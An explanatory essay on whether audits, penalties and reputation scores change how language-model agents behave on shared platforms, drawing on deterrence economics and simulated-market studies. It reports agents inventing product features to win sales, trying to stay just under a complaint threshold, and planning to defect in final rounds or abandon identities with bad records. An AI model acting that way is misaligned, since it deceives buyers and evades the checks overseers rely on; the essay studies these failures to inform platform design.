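# Whether audits, penalties and reputation change how AI agents behave on shared platforms

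## What can review, penalties and reputation change on an agent platform?

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most current agents use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Software around the model turns some of its output into actions, such as querying a database, making a payment or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and can alter, replace or withdraw it.

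Agents with different operators increasingly meet on platforms such as marketplaces, social networks and work systems, where they act under common rules. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation, one of which pays the other to give way. Simpler trade already takes place through x402, a protocol that lets software buy data, computation and other online services. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) dates its launch to May 2025. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for a reputation system, calls x402 the largest marketplace for agents. According to the proposal, anyone on open networks of this kind can list a service under any description, and an agent that wants to buy has little to help it tell a reliable seller from a fraudulent one.

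Platforms review work, penalise faults and publish records. Better agent behaviour is only one way these measures could improve the platform.

### One market in detail

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a simulated market in which 25 agents buy and sell work such as data analysis and document editing. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM 4.7 Flash, with five agents on each model. None of these models is among the strongest today.

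In every round, an agent receives tasks from its simulated owner. The rules forbid it to do them itself, so it posts them on the market. Other agents send sealed bids, each with a price and a plan, and the poster picks a winner based on the bids and the bidders' past records. After the winner does the work, the poster inspects the result without seeing its benchmark score and decides how much to pay, from half of the agreed price to all of it. The market records the payment in both agents' histories. Every six rounds, it removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

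Assignment is the decision about which agent gets which task. In Diagon the poster makes this decision, though on other platforms a coordinating agent or the platform itself does. An audit checks an agent's work or conduct against a standard, using records or outputs; the poster's inspection is a simple audit. A penalty is a loss that follows when a review finds a fault. It can be a fine, a lower score, less work or, at the extreme, removal. In Diagon the poster can hold back up to half of the price. A reputation score is a number that summarises an agent's past conduct and that others can use when choosing an agent. Diagon's score is the average share of the agreed price that an agent has received as a contractor, with a separate figure for what it has paid out as a poster. Platforms can also use far more elaborate formulas.

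In Diagon, contractors received less than the agreed price for 14% of the work that met an adequate standard on the benchmark, so a penalty does not prove that the work was faulty.

### Keeping records, examining them and answering for them

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, auditing and accountability. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge its conduct later. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence and checking it against a policy. Both aim at accountability, which exists when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and, if it did not, who was responsible.

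Nian and colleagues set five conditions for a defensible audit, one of which is a usable record. In their running example, a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. Suppose that company policy required a human to approve such messages, and that the log lists every email and database query but has no field for approvals. An auditor who reads the whole log cannot determine whether the agent complied with the policy, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

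Evidence alone does not hold anyone accountable. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) survey how law, political science and public administration use the word "accountability", and find that it centres on a relation between two parties. One party gives an account of its conduct, and the other has the standing to question that account and pass judgment, which may lead to a sanction. They also draw on work about public institutions that separates the capacities to publish information, demand explanations and impose sanctions. An institution can have any of these without the next. For example, a marketplace might show star ratings but give nobody a way to demand an explanation from a seller for a bad job or penalise it afterwards.

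Sanctions are only one possible outcome. Cranefield and Oren list correcting the error, compensating whoever suffered from it, and changing procedures to prevent a repeat. Changing procedures matters a good deal for software, because the operator is often better placed to do it than the agent.

### Four routes to a lower fault rate

Suppose a platform introduces audits and scores, and a smaller share of its tasks goes wrong afterwards. This can happen in four ways.

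An audit, a penalty or a score may lead the same agent to act differently, which is a response. Tasks may move from some agents to others while each agent works as before, which is reallocation. Agents may join, leave or lose their place on the platform, which is entry and exit. Or an operator may read the review and change the agent or its instructions, which is a repair.

The total does not show which of these happened. For example, if agent A gets 10% of its tasks wrong, agent B gets 40% wrong, and each does half of the work, the platform's fault rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.

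| What changes | Who does the work | Fault rates | Platform's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A 50%, B 50% | A 10%, B 40% | 25% |
| Reallocation | A 80%, B 20% | A 10%, B 40% | 16% |
| Response or repair | A 50%, B 50% | A 10%, B 22% | 16% |
| B leaves, C joins | A 50%, C 50% | A 10%, C 22% | 16% |

In general, if agent i does a share sᵢ of the tasks and gets a fraction fᵢ of them wrong, the platform's rate is F = Σ sᵢfᵢ. Marking the later values with a prime, the change in it splits exactly into two sums:

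F′ − F = Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ) fᵢ + Σ s′ᵢ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers every change in who does the work, including agents whose share rises from zero or falls to zero. The second covers changes in how well each agent works. In each of the table's three altered rows, one sum is −9 percentage points and the other is zero.

When the failure rate falls from 25% to 16%, customers are equally well off whether the platform moved tasks from B to A or B itself improved, but only until conditions change. Suppose the platform handles 100 tasks a day and A can do at most 80. If demand doubles, B has to take the other 120. If the improvement came from reallocation, B still fails at 40% of its tasks and the platform's failure rate rises to 28%, which is worse than at the start. If B had improved to a 22% failure rate, the platform's rate is about 17%. Improvement through exit has a similar limit, because B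 may go on failing at 40% on another platform, whose customers then bear the failures.

To separate the routes, an observer needs each agent's share and fault rate, before and after. Even those figures can mislead if the kind of task changes too. Suppose B fails on 60% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones, and its old workload was an even mix, which gives the 40%. If customers who have seen its score now send it hard tasks only 5% of the time, its measured rate falls to 22%, although it does each kind of task as badly as before. Response and repair both appear as an improvement in the same agent, so to tell them apart an observer also has to know whether the operator changed anything in between.

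In one condition of Diagon, Liu and colleagues told each agent which family of models its trading partners belonged to. Trade between families fell sharply because agents came to prefer partners built on the same model as themselves. Neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved, though the researchers had thought they might. So a signal can change who gets a great many tasks without sending them to better workers. When the researchers raised turnover to six times the normal pace, removing three agents every three rounds, both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell severely.

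Repair is easiest to see in an invented scenario from Cranefield and Oren, in which robots and drones from several countries help after an earthquake. A mapping drone crashes in freezing weather. An inquiry finds that its battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country, and the human in charge sends every drone a corrected check. A fine would not have helped, since the drone had no better check to use. An inquiry can also lead to a bad repair. In the same scenario, an earlier inquiry leads the same person to postpone maintenance so that the drones can map more often, and several of them later stop working as a result.

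### How a penalty reaches a language-model agent

Penalties for people depend so heavily on memory and on having something at stake that both are easy to overlook. A shop assistant who is reprimanded for making a false claim about a product will usually remember it the next morning, without being reminded before each customer. She will also care, because the reprimand can affect her wage, her job and what her colleagues think of her.

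A language model has no such memory of its own. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and on its context, the text in front of it at that moment. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, notes that information can also be stored outside the model, in places such as logs, user profiles and databases, from which the surrounding software copies selected pieces into the context. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a function from an input text to an answer, with nothing carried over from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that without a store of past episodes, every episode is the agent's first, and the agent repeats its mistakes.

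Suppose a platform cuts agent B's rating from 4.5 stars to 3.9, then sends it a new task. If the prompt that B's software assembles for its model mentions neither the rating nor the reason for the cut, the model receives the same input it would have received without the penalty, so the penalty can't affect its behaviour. Customers may leave B because of the lower rating, but that reallocates work to other agents without changing how B behaves.

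The penalty could affect B's decisions through four channels. The most direct is the context, which can include a notice of the penalty, the current score, or a warning of what will happen after a fault. This works from the next call until the text drops out of the context.

Stored memory can make the effect of a penalty last, but only if the agent retrieves it. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) models an agent's output as depending on its current observations and whatever it retrieves from memory, so a record of the penalty that is not retrieved has no influence. Retrieval depends heavily on the software. *Memorix* (2026), which covers how agents choose among stored memories, notes that ordinary workspace files enter the context only when the agent opens them, and that packaged skills load only a name and short description by default. A file of past reprimands could therefore go unread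 for months. The agents in Diagon were better equipped, because each kept a written statement of its beliefs, which it revised every round, and a set of notes it could read and add to.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a visible score may not be enough to change how agents behave. In its experiment, language-model merchants wrote product listings in a simulated marketplace. Each merchant could see its own star rating, which fell when customers complained, and a low rating reduced its sales. The models were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all well behind the current frontier. The penalty alone barely changed how many product features the merchants invented. They invented fewer when the software also responded to a drop in rating by inserting a short note with instructions to watch reputation and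 sales and reconsider whatever might have hurt them. When the note stayed in memory, the invented share of added features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. When it did not, merchants went back to inventing features once their ratings had recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty. But they report that merchants were also more honest when a version of the note appeared in every round, whether or not they faced a penalty. The text in the agents' context may therefore account for most of the effect, with the penalty determining when it appeared. Either way, a platform that lowers an agent's score still has to get the agent to take account of it.

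Training is the third channel. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples or ratings, and Lin stresses that this rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the effect carries over to every later task. But training is slow and usually controlled by the company that made the model. A marketplace's fine changes the weights only if someone turns the episode into training data. Penalties are simpler to apply to agents that learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behavior to a numerical reward, because the designer can subtract the penalty from the reward.

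The fourth channel is the operator, who remembers penalties and generally cares about them. A fine or a loss of business falls on whoever owns the agent's account, and that owner can rewrite the agent's instructions, switch to another model, add a check or withdraw the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin cites, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

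Legal scholars have long doubted that penalties aimed at the machine itself could work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article by Noam Kolt, argues that fines, dismissal and disgrace deter people because people value money, freedom and reputation, which AI agents do not by default. It cites an earlier argument by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey that a penalty deters a robot only if its algorithm takes the penalty into account. Language models loosen that condition somewhat, since a sentence in the prompt can sometimes make a model respond to a penalty, which once required reprogramming. In the marketplace experiment, under strong pressure to win sales, a warning that spelled out the reputation penalty reduced the share of added features that were invented to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, while the share stayed above 70% for the two open models. Kolt's other objection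 is harder to overcome. Much of the harm that agents do comes from a lack of competence, as when a customer-service agent meets a situation unlike anything in its training, and the threat of a penalty does not help an agent do a task it is incapable of doing.

Much therefore depends on operators, but penalties can miss them too. Gatta and colleagues point out that where new identities are easy to create, whoever controls an agent can abandon an identity whose reputation is ruined and start again under another name. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes to prevent this by tying each agent's identity to its owner's verified legal identity before the agent may enter the market. It also suggests having agents put up assets that they forfeit after a serious breach.

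## When does it pay an agent to behave well?

Economists who study deterrence usually start with an offender who weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the loss to expect from it. The modern version comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Suppose an agent can gain g by cheating on one job, the platform detects cheating with probability p, and detection costs the agent a penalty F. Cheating is then unprofitable if

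g ≤ pF

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, an expected punishment of $100. If an agent gains g = 10 by misbehaving and is caught with probability p = 0.2, its total loss when caught, F, has to be at least 50 for the expected loss to match the gain. F includes any gain the platform takes back, so a platform that takes back the 10 needs a further fine of at least 40.

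Checking work is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a platform might prefer to inspect 1% of jobs and set the penalty at 1,000. One difficulty is that penalties have to grow with the offence. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. A marketplace that expels agents for any fault creates the same problem.

Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, as Stigler observes, because they reduce the difference between the expected penalties for honest and dishonest behaviour. If the platform penalises honest agents with probability r, the condition becomes g ≤ (p − r)F. With r at 5%, the penalty in the example has to rise from 50 to about 67. Posters in the Diagon market underpaid 14% of adequate work, and with r at that level the penalty has to rise to about 167.

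A large fine also has its full effect only if the agent can pay it. Shavell (2005) analyses people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. They engage in risky activities too often and take too little care, because they can't lose more than they own. If an agent's account holds 30 and the platform can reach nothing else, a fine of 1,000 takes only 30, and the platform would have to catch at least one cheat in three to deter cheating that gains the agent 10.

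### Future business as the penalty

Many platforms rely less on fines than on the threat of lost work. Suppose an honest agent earns π in every round and values income one round away at β times its present worth. The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1 and reflects both impatience and the chance that the agent will no longer be in business. If the platform expels the agent for good, the agent loses βπ + β²π + β³π and so on, which adds up to βπ/(1 − β). This sum takes the place of F:

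g ≤ p × βπ/(1 − β)

When β is 0.95, the future is worth 19 rounds of income, so with g = 10 and p = 0.2 the agent stays honest if it earns at least 2.6 a round. If β drops to 0.8, the future is worth only four rounds, and the agent has to earn at least 12.5 a round to stay honest. The same condition applies to an agent that could cheat repeatedly, because it faces the same choice every round until the platform catches it.

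### When a new account costs 5

So far the agent has had no way to escape its record. Now suppose that whoever controls it can open a new account for 5, and that customers treat new accounts as well as old ones. Abandoning the old account then costs 5, whatever penalty the platform has attached to it. If c is the cost of starting again, the condition becomes

g ≤ p × min(F, c)

If an agent can lose at most c = 5, misbehaving for a gain of 10 is worthwhile even when detection is certain and the official penalty is a million, so better audits can't remove the incentive.

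In practice, c also includes the income an agent loses while it builds a new record. This loss can be very small if records are easy to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) puts the cost of fabricating a reputation at between $0.0027 and $0.055 on three blockchains.

A platform can also reduce g, the gain from cheating. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score doesn't limit the money at risk, so a buying agent that makes payments based only on high scores can lose any amount. A cap on what buyers entrust to an agent would limit g. In the example, with c = 5 and p = 0.2, the cap would have to keep g at or below 1.

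One cheat with ten accounts could still take 1 from each. Accounts that one party controls but presents as independent are called Sybil identities. *AgentValve* therefore considers networks in which agents extend limited trust to one another. Adding fake accounts to a cluster, or having them vouch for each other more generously, does not increase the total trust that honest agents extend to the cluster.

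### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

A platform can also make new accounts less attractive. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much honest newcomers lose as a result.

In one model, players meet a random partner every round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Players don't know in advance when they will leave, which matters because a player who knew that a round was its last would have no future business to lose.

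If names are permanent, one round of punishment can be enough to deter cheating. A player who cheats gains 1, but the next partner cheats in return, and the player loses 2 if it is still in the game. If α is the probability that the player has left by then, the expected loss is 2(1 − α), so cooperation holds as long as 2(1 − α) ≥ 1. If players can freely take new names, a cheat comes back as a newcomer and loses nothing.

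If all players refused to cooperate once anyone had cheated, they could in theory keep each other honest, but a single typing error, or one player who enjoys causing trouble, would ruin the market for everybody. Friedman and Resnick found a rule, which they call "paying your dues", that works in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. A name with a clean record is then worth more than a new one, by just enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

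If a share α = 10% of players leaves each round, players stay for ten rounds on average and would earn 10 in total if names were permanent. Under the dues rule, established players cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time. A newcomer loses about 1.05 on average in its first round and recovers roughly half of that later by collecting dues from others. The average payoff falls by α/(2 − α), which is about 5% here and 11% if a fifth of the players leave each round. Markets with a high turnover of agents would therefore lose more when identities are easy to replace.

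Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better under these conditions. Starting newcomers on small jobs is less efficient than cheating them, because nobody gains what newcomers lose by getting smaller jobs.

An entry fee avoids the waste if all players are alike, since the money only changes hands. It works badly if some players are much richer than others. In one example, rich players value money one hundredth as much as poor players do. With α at 10%, the fee must exceed 111 to stop rich players from cheating and re-entering, but poor players will pay at most 10, because that is all they can expect to earn over their whole stay.

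Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per marketplace. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and uses cryptography to certify the pseudonym without learning what it is. Participants distrust anyone without a certificate, so honest newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust. This is less intrusive than tying every agent to a verified legal identity, though people could still borrow each other's identities to get extra certificates. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, because each operator can run many copies of an agent.

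### When a good record is worth stealing with

In Friedman and Resnick's game, a player's gain from cheating a cooperative partner doesn't depend on the player's record. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta and colleagues, instead models a good reputation as attracting more business, so a trusted agent can gain more by cheating but also has more to lose.

Only the agent, or whoever controls it, acts strategically. Customers simply send more business to agents with better records. A record has a level (how good the ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). Together they determine v, the volume of business customers entrust to the agent.

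Each round, the agent chooses whether to be honest or steal. If it is honest, it earns a fee f on each unit of volume and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its future ratings. If it steals, it takes a share θ of the volume, pays c to re-enter the market, and starts again with a newcomer's small volume, v₀. It compares the value of the two options, including expected future earnings.

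The comparison is easiest when records change so slowly that an agent's volume stays roughly constant. If a newcomer's volume is too small to be worth stealing, honesty pays when

θv − c + βfv₀/(1 − β) ≤ fv/(1 − β)

The left side is the value of taking the money, buying a new identity and then earning a newcomer's fees. The right side is the value of earning fees on the present volume indefinitely.

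The table applies this formula with values from Gatta and colleagues' simulations: θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, c = 0.05 and v₀ = 0.01, with a maximum volume of 1. In the last row, the agent must also put up a deposit worth 10% of its volume, which it forfeits if it steals. Locking up the deposit costs the agent 3% of the deposit each round.

| Agent | Value of stealing and restarting | Value of staying honest |
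|---|---|---|
| Volume 0.3, β = 0.9 | 0.165 | 0.180 |
| Volume 1, β = 0.9 | 0.655 | 0.600 |
| Volume 1, β = 0.95 | 0.661 | 1.200 |
| Volume 1, β = 0.9, deposit of 10% | 0.555 | 0.570 |

With β at 0.9 and no deposit, the agent is honest until its volume passes about 0.45 and then steals, so customers should worry most about the agents with the best records. In this slow-moving case, temptation grows with reputation whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β), meaning that one theft brings in more than a permanent stream of fees on the same volume. When β is 0.95, the fees are worth more, and a good reputation makes the agent safer.

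The formula assumes that an agent that starts again stays small. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, allowing records to recover. When each round moved the record 0.1% of the way towards its new value, the boundary between honesty and theft barely differed from the formula's. With faster updating, the difference grew, and temptation no longer rose with reputation at every level. The formula is therefore a poor guide to a marketplace where a few good reviews can establish a new seller.

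### What deposits and lasting identities change

A deposit works even when the agent doesn't care about its reputation, because the agent has already handed over the money. With the table's values and β at 0.9, a deposit of about 8% of volume keeps the largest agent honest. An agent on its last job, with no future fees to protect and no need for a new identity, would need a deposit of about 66%. A platform that can count on future business can therefore require a much smaller deposit.

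These figures assume that the platform catches every theft. If it caught only one in five, the deposit would have to be five times as large to produce the same expected loss. Even that would not be enough, because an undetected thief would keep its record and could steal again. Someone also has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit, and Friedman and Resnick focused on entry fees partly because online communities often distrust a central authority with that power.

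Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that stay honest, a larger deposit requirement never increases the effort they put into quality and can reduce it. Locking up money makes each job less profitable, so the agent has less reason to earn the ratings that would bring in more business. They advise platforms to require no larger a deposit than is needed to prevent theft. They leave for later research the case where the deposit costs the agent more than the fee, so that honest work loses money.

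Gatta and colleagues find that theft is generally more attractive to an agent that keeps its old name with a lower rating than to one that has to start from nothing. The old name still has a long track record, and some customers will respond to it. A permanent name therefore deters theft only if the platform ties the offence to it firmly enough to destroy most of its value, or if the name can be traced to a person who can be sued or barred from coming back.

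### Whose payoff is it?

Becker's theory assumes a decision-maker that compares expected gains and losses, which a language model may not do. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), the theory predicts that compliance will rise with the size and likelihood of the penalty, and that the wording of the rule will make no difference. The paper says earlier research had not systematically tested whether this theory or competing ones describe language models.

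The theory does not always describe people either. The paper cites a study in which day-care centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a fee for coming late.

Wording appears to affect how language models behave. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), older models, including GPT-4o and Mistral, played a repeated game in which they could cooperate with or betray each other. They often reversed their behaviour when the researchers switched the language from English to Vietnamese, although the payoffs were the same. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that letting players punish each other, which greatly increases cooperation among people, produced no such gain among language-model agents.

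The discount factor β is also hard to interpret when the agent is a language model. Gatta and colleagues tie it to how often clients arrive, but a model that carries nothing over from one call to the next has no stake in future clients. Its operator does have a stake in them, and usually owns the deposit too. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) bases a system of governance on the operator's stake. Every agent in the design has a traceable human owner, who receives its rewards and sanctions and so has a reason to make sure it behaves well.

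The inequalities therefore make more sense as statements about operators. The gain g is what an operator could gain by telling an agent to cheat or tolerating its cheating, and F is what the operator could lose. An agent might cheat even when this hurts its operator, or stay honest when cheating would benefit the operator.

Many faults bring the operator no gain at all, because the agent simply made a mistake. What matters then is whether the operator will pay to prevent them. If a check costs k per task and lowers the fault rate by d, it is worth buying when

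k ≤ d × p × F

Suppose a check reduces faults from 10% of tasks to 2%, the platform detects a fifth of faults, and the penalty for each detected fault is 50. The check saves the operator an average of 0.08 × 0.2 × 50 = 0.8 per task, so the operator will buy it for 0.7 per task but not for 1. If the operator can avoid the penalty by abandoning the account and opening a new one for 5, the saving falls to 0.08 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.08, and almost any check will seem too expensive.

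## Does a penalty change what an individual agent does?

An operator can calculate whether a check is worth its price, but it takes an experiment to find out how, or whether, the agent doing the work responds to a penalty. The marketplace study by Yang and colleagues is the most useful experiment so far because it partly separates the effect of losing reputation from the effect of the text that drew the agent's attention to that loss.

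### A market where invented features sell

Yang and colleagues built their market from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and almost 800,000 products. In the main test of behaviour, 30 brands, each with a language model as its merchant, compete over six rounds. Every round, the merchant sees some of its product's true features, its rivals' listings and its own star rating, and then writes a new listing. The merchant is told to maximise long-run sales and that sales depend on the rating, but not that inventing features lowers the rating.

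The researchers hold back some of a product's true features, so there are always missing features a merchant could guess. The fabrication rate is the share of the merchant's added features that the full product record doesn't support. Adding "waterproof", for example, counts as fabrication only if the record doesn't support it, so a correct guess doesn't count against the merchant.

When tested as shoppers, four language models usually preferred a listing with invented features to an honest listing for the same product. With just one invented feature, Gemma-3-27B chose the false listing 80% of the time, the lowest rate of the four. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose it at least 95% of the time.

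Asking merchants to be honest had little effect. The researchers tried six wordings, including a polite request, a strict prohibition, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. When the prompt also pressed merchants to beat their competitors, they fabricated 43% to 93% of the features they added, depending on the model and the wording, compared with 82% to 99% with no honesty instruction. Only the warning about the reputation penalty made a large difference, and only for the two closed models.

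### A penalty based on complaints

The platform in this market can't check whether a product is waterproof. It only sees complaints, which are a poor guide, because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A merchant's complaint rate is

D = p_det(r) × H + p_false × (1 − H) + random noise

Here r is the merchant's reputation, from 0 to 1, which the merchant sees as a rating of up to five stars. H is the harm done by invented features, p_det is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and p_false is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains. The simulation assumes that buyers examine the claims of trusted merchants less closely, so p_det falls as r rises.

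After each round, the merchant's reputation recovers slightly and the platform then subtracts a penalty:

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The last part exempts complaints up to a tolerance, τ. Satisfied buyers complain about 5% of the time in the basic simulation and τ is about 7.5%, so an honest merchant normally loses nothing. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for merchants with better reputations. With λ at about 3.6, a five-star merchant loses 4.6 times as much as a merchant with no reputation for the same excess of complaints. The platform sets c, the overall severity. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, 10 points over the tolerance, a five-star merchant loses 0.46c and a merchant with half that rating loses 0.28c.

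The tolerance protects honest sellers. They kept 100% of their sales under this penalty, but only 89% when the researchers removed the tolerance from the formula. Under a flat penalty of three times the complaint rate, they kept 91%, because mistaken complaints held their ratings down permanently. Under three established ways of scoring sellers, they kept 96%.

A platform could estimate τ from the complaint rates it already has, since honest sellers cluster at the low end as long as they are the largest group. It can't estimate λ this way because it never learns which buyers a seller misled. Yang and colleagues assume a value for λ and leave estimating it to later work.

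The extra severity for trusted sellers also compensates less than it seems to for the lower rate of complaints about them, because the platform subtracts the tolerance from the complaint rate before applying the multiplier. Suppose two merchants each mislead a fifth of their buyers. Misled buyers complain 92% of the time about the merchant with no reputation and 20% of the time about the one with five stars, a ratio of 4.6, which corresponds to λ = 3.6. The complaint rates across all buyers are then 22.4% and 8%. The first merchant loses 0.149c, and the second loses only 0.023c, even after the platform multiplies its penalty by 4.6.

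### Four versions of the same merchant

To find out whether the penalty changed the merchants' behaviour, Yang and colleagues ran each merchant in four versions.

| Version | Does fabrication lower the rating? | Text added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | A generic suggestion to review its work |
| C | Yes | The same generic suggestion |
| D | Yes | A note about the fall in rating and sales |

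Software added the note in version D only after the merchant's rating had fallen. Versions B and C received the generic text, which was about as long as the note, in the same rounds. The generic text asked the merchant to think about how its listings were organised and worded, and didn't mention ratings, sales or honesty.

The generic text in B had almost no effect, and every model's fabrication rate stayed within four percentage points of its rate in A. Adding the penalty in C also changed very little. Merchants in C could see their own ratings and sales, but they kept inventing features as they lost business.

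In version D, by contrast, the penalty and the note together reduced the fabrication rate compared with B. The rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points on the two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by 17 and 34 points on the two closed models. The drop was larger on the open models partly because they fabricated more when there was no penalty, so their rates had more room to drop.

These figures come from the version with memory, in which a reminder stayed in the prompt from the first fall in rating until the end of the run. Fabrication settled at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. Without memory, the reminder appeared only in the round after a fall, so merchants relapsed once their ratings had recovered.

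### Self-interest or obedience?

Yang and colleagues attribute the merchants' new honesty to self-interest for two reasons. The merchants lied when lying had no consequences and stopped when it lost them sales, and the note did not mention honesty or name a feature to remove.

The note's text, printed in an appendix, is much more directive than the description in the body of the paper. It attributes the fall to whatever the merchant changed in its last listing and tells the merchant to "Reverse that specific change this round." The reminder used for memory forbids the merchant to bring the change back. In this market the last change was often an invented feature, so a merchant that just followed these instructions would become more honest whether or not it cared about sales.

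The researchers would have needed a fifth version, with the text of the note but no penalty, to separate the two explanations. Versions A and B had no penalty, but they didn't include the note either. However, a variant of the note that appeared in every round made merchants more honest even without a penalty, which points towards obedience. Merchants in version C barely changed when they lost sales without being told what to do about it, which counts somewhat against the self-interest explanation.

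The researchers also examined the reasons merchants gave for their changes. In version D, merchants blamed a fall in rating or sales on one of their own claims in 62% to 80% of their explanations. They almost never did so when lying carried no penalty. This is weak evidence, because the note had just given them that explanation.

In a further comparison, Yang and colleagues replaced the note with a permanent statement that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower rating and fewer buyers. Under the penalty, 27% to 69% of the explanations then took the self-correcting form, but the fabrication rate stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with the note. They conclude that naming an incentive changes what a merchant says, but that its behavior changes only when it experiences the penalty. However, both groups experienced the penalty, and only the note gave a specific instruction. These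 models may be better at following an instruction than at working out what a general rule implies for their next listing.

Two other tests would help. In the first, the merchant receives a neutral notice that its rating has fallen from 4.5 to 3.9, with no advice. A merchant that cares about its sales should look for the cause by itself. In the second, mistaken complaints lower the rating just after the merchant has added a true feature. An obedient merchant would delete the feature, but one that understood its situation might keep it.

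Whatever the merchants' motives, the note belongs to their own software, so a platform would depend on operators to install it.

### Why buyers gain even if sellers keep lying

The penalty can protect buyers even if no merchant changes its behaviour, because it shifts sales away from merchants with low ratings, so fewer buyers come across their invented claims. Yang and colleagues report that their penalty produced the best overall result for all four models, counting both the harm to buyers and the sales lost by honest sellers. However, they tested every penalty on merchants that also received the note, so the result combines the effects of the shift in sales and the change in behaviour. The gain from the shift alone is unknown.

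The tolerance allows a different kind of cheating, in which a merchant makes up just enough to stay below it. A merchant that calculated this perfectly could continue forever without losing any reputation, but it would mislead only about 2% of buyers. That share would be about 9% if misled buyers complained only 30% of the time, and 12.5% if satisfied buyers complained by mistake 20% of the time. The reputation system fails completely when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones.

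The researchers explained the tolerance to the language models, without giving its value, and told them to stay just under it. The models overshot, inventing 47% to 77% of the features they added, and misled 24% to 35% of buyers while their ratings collapsed. A more capable model might well do less damage per round but be much harder to catch.

### Sellers whose ratings cost them nothing

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the older model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, a profit of $4. A low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3, a profit of $1, but a seller that advertises it as high quality sells it for $8 and makes $6. Buyers discover the quality after paying and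 give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In every round, the researchers interviewed the sellers about five known weaknesses of reputation systems. Each question described a situation and offered two answers, one of which exploited the weakness. The software didn't store the interviews in the sellers' memory, so they couldn't affect later rounds.

| Weakness | Answer that exploits it | Share choosing it |
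|---|---|---|
| The market is about to close | Sell low quality in the last round | 100% |
| Sellers can start again | Drop an identity with a bad record | 63% |
| New sellers have no record | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing | 43% |
| Good ratings are cheap to earn on small sales | Cut prices to collect ratings quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear late | Cheat before the bad ratings show | 16% |

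Lei and colleagues take the 100% to mean that every seller plans to defect at the end, but the wording of their question calls for some caution. They asked whether the seller would switch to low quality if it imagined that this was the final round and that its reputation was about to disappear. They pointed out that switching would maximise profit, and gave the alternative as "remain honest". They didn't ask whether the seller would advertise the goods falsely, although the switch would be profitable only with false advertising. In the question about starting again, they told each seller that it had already committed fraud, whether or not it had. The question about cutting prices described something that sellers in this market couldn't do, because the platform fixed the prices.

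The sellers acted less deceptively than their interview answers suggested. In the runs with interviews, about 26% of the units they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high quality, and they took a new identity in about 11 of every 100 decisions. In the runs that the researchers used to compare market rules, the share of false listings was about 13%. The sellers' written reasoning discussed deception more often in rounds 8 to 10, which fits the interviews, but the published tables don't give the share of false listings in the last round.

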